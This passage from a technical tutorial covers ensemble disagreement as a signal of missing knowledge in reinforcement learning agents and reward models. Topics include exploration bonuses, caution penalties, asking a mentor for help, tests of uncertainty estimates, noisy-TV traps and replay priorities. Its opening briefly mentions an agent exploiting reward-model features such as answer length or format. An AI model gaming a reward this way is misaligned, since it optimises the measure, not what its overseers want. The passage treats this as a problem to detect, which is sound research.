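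Prior networks should help with the second kind, because they produce disagreement far from the data even where trained networks extrapolate alike. This works only if the prior's output changes with the feature that the agent exploits, such as length or format. None of these experiments with language models used priors. The copying error used by Yu and colleagues is the closest substitute, because it rises for unusual answers even when several reward models would agree on them. Eisenstein and colleagues also recommend methods that measure distance from the training comparisons.

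### Asking for help

The robot needs a fallback for when the disagreement exceeds a threshold, and one option is to ask a person. If an engineer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of disagreement on familiar cells, the robot will ask on about 5% of familiar moves and, with a good signal, on most unfamiliar ones.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested such thresholds without an ensemble. The agent had trained on video game levels where a coin was always at the far right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Whenever the signal being tested crossed the threshold, a second agent trained on the new levels chose the move. Some signals measured how unsure the agent was of its next action, and others measured how unusual the image or the agent's internal features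 were.

Every signal improved the results, but asking for help at random moments worked better than asking when uncertain about actions, and about as well as asking when observations looked unusual. Agents that asked when unsure of their actions mostly did so after reaching the wall, when they had already made the mistake. Trinh and colleagues found evidence that the agent's internal features did not represent the coin, so no signal computed from them could respond to it.

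The same limitation applies to reward predictors that share a trunk. Five separate predictors would do better only if some learned to predict reward from the coin and others from the right-hand wall. Both rules fit the training levels equally well, but the networks may all learn the simpler one.

### The price of caution

An agent that overestimates the reward in a room goes there and discovers its error, but one that underestimates it stays away, so the error remains. Suppose room A in the first example always gives a reward of 0.9. The robot that subtracts disagreement chooses room B every time and gets 0.4 less reward per episode than it would in room A. Its predictions for room A barely change, because it never collects data there. Two visits would change its choice, because with stored noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ the disagreement would fall to about 0.35, and room A would score 0.55 against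 0.47 for room B.

Small penalties can also add up until a robot won't move at all. If every familiar cell has a leftover disagreement of 0.05 and $c = 1$, the penalties on a 15-move trip to the dock total 0.70 after discounting, which is less than the reward's value of 0.86. With $c = 1.25$ they total 0.87, and a robot that can stand still without a penalty will never leave. Subtracting a baseline, as the earlier section did for a bonus, is therefore just as useful for a penalty.

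In the experiments by Singha, the cautious agent reached the goal reliably only after about 400 of its 500 episodes. The ordinary agent found the trap much sooner, so the delay was worthwhile in this task, but it would have had no benefit in a task without traps.

A penalty can also degrade the data for the next reward model. McKinney and colleagues gave a simulated running cheetah more training between rounds of comparisons, up to 8 million steps in total instead of 1 million. The original agent ran better, but new agents trained on its reward model ran worse. They attribute this to the comparisons coming almost entirely from good running, so the reward model learned little about the bad running that every new agent starts with. A penalty that steers an agent away from unfamiliar behaviour would narrow its data in the same way.

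Avoiding unfamiliar choices loses no information when the data are fixed. Yu and colleagues penalize uncertainty instead of rewarding it because a language model that picks one of its answers after training learns nothing from the choice, so an unfamiliar answer adds risk without providing information. An agent that is still learning can separate exploration from caution by using one policy to explore in a simulator or under supervision and another, with the penalty, to act where mistakes are serious. A robot's request for help can serve both aims if the robot stores the person's answer as training data, because the predictors then learn about an unfamiliar room without the robot entering it.

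## Testing whether disagreement measures missing knowledge

Exploration bonuses and caution penalties rely on the assumption that disagreement is high because data are missing. An engineer can check this on a fixed set of transitions, without a policy.

| Test | Procedure | Good result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Add independent visits to a state. Separately, replay the old visits for longer | Disagreement falls with new visits and ignores extra replay | It ignores new visits, or falls with replay alone |
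| Held-out | Leave one region out of training | Disagreement is higher there than in familiar states | The two sets of values overlap |
| Error | Compare disagreement with the error on fresh data | Larger disagreement goes with larger errors | No relation, or the reverse |
| Noise | Repeat an action with a random reward many times | Disagreement keeps shrinking | It stays high because the reward is random |

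### New data and replayed data

The data test involves training the ensemble on 1, 4, 16 and 64 independent visits to one noisy state. With stored noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and no pull towards the prior, disagreement should be about 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06. Training the 16-visit ensemble for ten times as long should leave disagreement at 0.13. With five members, the estimate of disagreement is accurate only to within about a third, so the test needs averages over many states or repeated runs.

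Dropout switches off random units and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. It fails this test because duplicating the dataset leaves the spread unchanged, as Osband and colleagues prove in Lemma 1. Training minimises the average loss over the data and the random choices of units, plus a penalty on the weights. Duplicating every data point does not change the average, so the best weights stay the same, as does the dropout rate, which the engineer sets in advance.

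For example, suppose a network has one weight $w$ and one unit that stays on with probability 0.9. It predicts $w/0.9$ when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If half of a coin's flips are heads, the best $w$ is 0.45, so the predictions are 0.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.15. After ten flips, this happens to be close to the correct value of 0.139. After 10,000 flips, dropout still gives 0.15, but the correct value is 0.005.

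An uncertainty measure should ignore duplicate data if they are replays of one visit, but not if they are independent coin flips that came out the same. The average loss is the same in both cases, so an ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights cannot distinguish them either. Storing random noise with each visit solves this problem, because a new visit gets new noise while a replay keeps the old noise. Osband and colleagues admit that their lemma is somewhat contrived. They also mention a later version of dropout that learns its dropout rate from the data, but note that there is no guarantee of how fast its uncertainty approaches the right value.

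They expected ensembles with priors and noisy data to pass this test, since the members' predictions start out different and converge as data accumulate. Charpentier and colleagues objected that there was "no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence" of this. Their objection is too strong for linear models, where Lemma 3 gives the exact posterior, but it was fair for deep networks.

Charpentier and colleagues also ran the test themselves, on agents that learned value functions for three small control tasks. Epistemic uncertainty fell during training for only one of the four methods, a network that estimates how densely the training data cover each state. With dropout and ensembles, it rose or did not settle. This is weak evidence about reward predictors, because a value function's targets change as the agent improves, and the predictions of an ensemble's members can spread apart just because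 returns grow. These ensembles also had no prior networks.

Later work on deep networks has had mixed results. The most favourable result comes from *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), which separates uncertainty due to randomness in training from uncertainty due to which data were sampled. Ensemble disagreement matched the training part closely, with a correlation of about 0.95 and a size within about 10%. Because the training part was larger, the paper concludes that ensembles capture most of an uncertainty estimate that becomes correct with enough data. However, it also suggests that practitioners may reduce their uncertainty more by training a bigger ensemble than by collecting data, which is a problem when disagreement is used to direct an agent to collect data.

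Disagreement can change even when the data do not. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that it shrinks as the models get larger, and finds the same effect in random forests, which average many decision trees. Ten forests of 64 trees disagreed less than ten single trees trained on the same points, especially in the gaps between the points. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) derives the variance of ensembles of very large models and finds that it differs from the usual Bayesian measure of uncertainty. An engineer should therefore repeat the data test after changing the network's size.

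Young tracked ensembles of eight networks on a problem where a hidden bit determined the answer. The correct epistemic uncertainty was always 0.368, on a scale where a fair coin flip has 0.69, but the ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Because the training data contained no information about the bit, every network learned the same hedged prediction. In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty correctly, half the members would have favored each value of the bit. Unlike a reward predictor, these networks trained across many simulated problems, but the result shows that training alone can make ensemble members agree.

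None of these studies tested deep reward predictors that used both prior networks and stored noise, so the objection still largely stands for that combination. The earlier evidence covers linear ensembles and, on one small grid, value functions.

Young also objects to a common version of the data test, in which researchers validate a method by showing that its uncertainty falls as the dataset grows. Suppose the robot visits the hallway a thousand times and never enters the locked room next to it. If the hallway holds no clues about the room, disagreement about the room should not fall. Uncertainty can even be right to rise. Young simulated two hypotheses that agree about a familiar region and differ only outside it. For a point outside the region, the uncertainty due to not knowing which hypothesis was true rose from 0.0115 with two familiar data points to 0.0145 with 32, because the extra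 points made the two predictions easier to tell apart. The data test should therefore measure disagreement where the new data arrive, and check that it does not fall where they reveal nothing.

### Held-out inputs

For the held-out test, an engineer leaves a room out of the training data and compares disagreement there with disagreement at familiar points. The detection score is computed from this comparison, as in the regression test of priors. The familiar points should also be ones that were not used in training, because a network may have memorised its training points.

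The difficulty of the test depends on which unfamiliar inputs it uses. Charpentier and colleagues replaced the agent's observations with random noise, about as unfamiliar as an input can be, and ensembles and dropout still scored poorly. The two methods that measure distance from the training data more directly scored very high. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a similar failure in graph neural networks. On classification tasks, the ensemble members' disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum, and they kept agreeing when the inputs changed and their errors grew.

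Khan and Šiljak tested three networks on unfamiliar physics by changing a simulation partway through each run. In the simulation, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and the networks predict the features that a frozen vision model will extract from the next camera image. Another network converts the features to block positions, so the researchers could measure errors in pixels.

| Change | Prediction error | Disagreement |
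|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| More friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | Not a physical change | × 1.13 |

An alarm went off in 5% of normal runs but only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the past camera frames with copies of the current one, which removed all information about motion. The one-step error changed by less than 3%, so the networks had hardly used the block's motion, which is what reveals a change in friction.

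Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not help, because networks that all ignore the motion will still agree. Separate prior networks could be an exception. A prior that reads all the frames gives a different output for each kind of motion, so the trainable network has to use the motion to cancel that output. Khan and Šiljak list random priors among the experiments still to do.

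Disagreement can reveal that an input is unfamiliar, but not that the reward for a familiar input has changed. If someone rewires the charging dock to give −1 instead of 1, the input is still the same cell, and the robot's five predictors all still predict 1. The robot can detect the change only by comparing its prediction with the reward it then receives.

### Actual errors

The error test compares disagreement with the distance between the ensemble's mean prediction and the true average reward. At a noisy state, the engineer has to average many fresh rewards to estimate the true average. If the engineer used a single reward instead, the correct prediction of 0.5 at the dock with the loose connector would show an error of 0.5 on every visit.

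Even a perfect measure of uncertainty does not have a correlation of 1 with the size of the error, because an uncertain prediction can be right by luck. Suppose half the states have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other half 0.4, and the ensemble's uncertainty estimate exactly matches the standard deviation in each state. The correlation is then only 0.63.

Khan and Šiljak found a rank correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and error for predictions one step ahead in familiar conditions, which is good by this standard. The correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15, about as far ahead as many agents plan. Pooling all the steps would have hidden this decline, because errors and disagreement both grow with the number of steps ahead. Across steps, the step count alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

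The correlation also depends on the situations in which the engineer measures it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five networks that predict future image features. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.678 in situations produced by a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 when the actions were random. An exploring agent spends much of its time in unusual situations, so a correlation measured in ordinary ones is little evidence of how good its bonus will be. A high correlation also does not rule out errors that all members share, since it can be high even if every prediction is too large by 1.

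### Comparing uncertain reward models

*RewardUQ* applies a form of the error test to reward models for chatbot answers. It compares four methods:

- Twenty small networks on top of a frozen language model, each with a penalty that pulls it towards its own starting weights.
- Eight copies of the language model that differ in small trainable adjustments to its layers, known as LoRA adapters.
- Dropout with 20 random masks in a language model trained directly on the comparisons, where the reward is how much more likely training has made an answer.
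- One linear layer on top of a frozen language model, with a formula for the Bayesian uncertainty of its weights.

Each method gives an answer a reward and an interval around it. The model counts as confident about a pair of answers if their intervals do not overlap. If $w$ is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, $C_T$ the share it ranks correctly with confidence and $C_F$ the share it ranks wrongly with confidence, the ranking score is

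$$\frac{C_T}{w+\alpha(1-w)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-w)+\alpha w}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score compares how often the model is confident when it is right and when it is wrong. With $\alpha = 1$, it is $C_T - C_F$. *RewardUQ* uses $\alpha = 0.2$ as a compromise, so its score partly rewards accuracy. The two invented models below each rank 80% of pairs correctly.

| Model | Right and confident | Wrong and confident | Score, $\alpha=0$ | Score, $\alpha=0.2$ |
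|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 40% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Always confident | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.40 |

The second model gets the higher score at $\alpha = 0.2$ even though its uncertainty carries no information. *RewardUQ* also limits the calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual probabilities, when choosing each method's settings. This should exclude some overconfident models.

The researchers trained on three sets of comparisons, with about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each, and tested on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. The Bayesian linear layer had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The choice of starting language model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward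 model. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than dropout and the LoRA ensemble. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

Dropout therefore did fairly well here, although it has been proven to fail the data test. The linear layer passes at least half of that test by construction, because its formula adds a term for each comparison, which lowers its uncertainty. *RewardUQ* did not include prior networks, compare uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar answers, or measure errors shared between ensemble members, so its ranking does not show which method an exploring or cautious agent should use.

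### The noisy TV

A noisy TV is a source of endless random novelty, such as a television showing static, that traps an agent rewarded for prediction errors. In a harder version, the agent has a remote control that switches to a random channel, so its own actions produce the novelty. An agent rewarded for disagreement should avoid the trap, because disagreement measures only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge.

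*CIG* tested this in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where an agent has to open doors, find keys and move obstacles in the right order. The agents received only an exploration bonus and no task reward, and the researchers counted how often the agents completed the task. In the noisy versions, the observation also contained random content that responded to the agent's actions. All the methods used the same underlying agent, with five runs each.

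| Method | What earns a bonus | Completed tasks with the noisy TV |
|---|---|---|
| RND (random network distillation) | Error in copying a random network | Almost none |
| ICM | Error in predicting what the agent's actions affect | Almost none |
| APT | Variety in the states visited | Almost none |
| E3B | Novelty within the episode | Almost none |
| E3B × P2E | Product of novelty and disagreement | Almost none |
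| P2E | Disagreement about the next state | Some on every task |
| *CIG* | Disagreement not already covered earlier in the plan | Most on every task |

*CIG* calls ensembles immune by construction to distraction by a noisy TV, but this holds only once the members have learned the average of the noisy outcomes. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the noisy TV reduced the area that P2E explored, though P2E still did better than the methods without an ensemble.

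Prior networks could also weaken the protection. The ensembles in *CIG* had no prior networks, and such ensembles can learn to ignore a screen that has no effect on their target. A random prior responds to every pixel, so each new picture changes its output, and the trainable network has to cancel that output on pictures it has never seen. If it can't, the members will disagree about every new picture, much as random network distillation gives each one a high bonus. The noise test should therefore include random inputs as well as random rewards.

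After 20 visits, an ensemble may well disagree more about a dock that gives a reward at random half the time than about one that always gives a reward, because a noisy average takes longer to learn. The ensemble fails the test only if its disagreement about the random dock stops shrinking with more visits.

### Separating the two uncertainties in replay

Randomness can also distort which transitions an agent learns from. Many agents replay a transition more often if the error of the value estimate on it is large, and a random reward keeps that error large forever. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* replaces the error with a ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty, using an ensemble whose members predict whole distributions. A transition's priority is

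$$\frac12\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta^2+\hat{\mathcal E}}{\hat{\mathcal A}}\right)$$

where $\hat{\mathcal E}$ and $\hat{\mathcal A}$ are the epistemic and aleatoric variances described in the first section, and $\delta$ is the distance from the ensemble's mean to the training target. The formula comes from the information that one noisy observation gives about an unknown average. If two actions both have $\delta = 0$ and $\hat{\mathcal E} = 0.04$, and their rewards have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2.1, the priorities are 0.80 and 0.005. One reward from the quiet action teaches the agent much more.

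The paper adds $\delta^2$ to the disagreement because ensemble members that start out identical, or collapse, can agree on a wrong answer. But the target includes the reward's noise, so $\delta^2$ does too. For an action the agent already knows perfectly, $\delta^2$ averages the same as $\hat{\mathcal A}$, so dividing by $\hat{\mathcal A}$ keeps the priority at about 0.35 however noisy the reward is. Without that division, the sum of $\delta^2$ and the disagreement would fail the noise test.

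In a test with five actions that had the same average reward but increasing noise, prioritizing replay by error concentrated training on the noisiest actions. The new priority gave more accurate estimates of the average rewards than this did, and it also beat prioritizing the actions the agent had trained on least. On 57 Atari games, an ensemble using the new priority had a higher median score than an identical ensemble using the error.

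### Why task scores are weak evidence

That Atari result shows that the priority is useful, but not that $\hat{\mathcal E}$ measures missing knowledge, because the formula combines three quantities and any of them could have produced the gain. Most evidence from exploration has the same problem. In MiniGrid's ObstructedMaze without noise, APT completed about twice as many tasks as *CIG*, though its bonus measures only the variety of states, not uncertainty. The bonus happened to suit the maze, and APT almost never succeeded with the noisy TV. On a puzzle with nine buttons, APT reached about as many configurations as *CIG* but pressed roughly ten times as many buttons.

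In their control tasks, Charpentier and colleagues also found that all four methods learned at about the same speed when agents explored by taking occasional random actions, although uncertainty fell with training in only one. The agents did not use their uncertainty to choose actions, so their scores could not have reflected this difference.

A good measure of uncertainty can also lead to a low task score, as the bonus based on exact visit counts did on the 2018 chain. *RewardUQ* therefore left out reinforcement learning, to separate the quality of the uncertainty from the effects of the training algorithm. When a task score is the only evidence, it is more informative if researchers change only the signal and include a noisy version of each task. On the noisy puzzle, however, the product of E3B and P2E explored more than it had without noise, and *CIG* offers no clear explanation.
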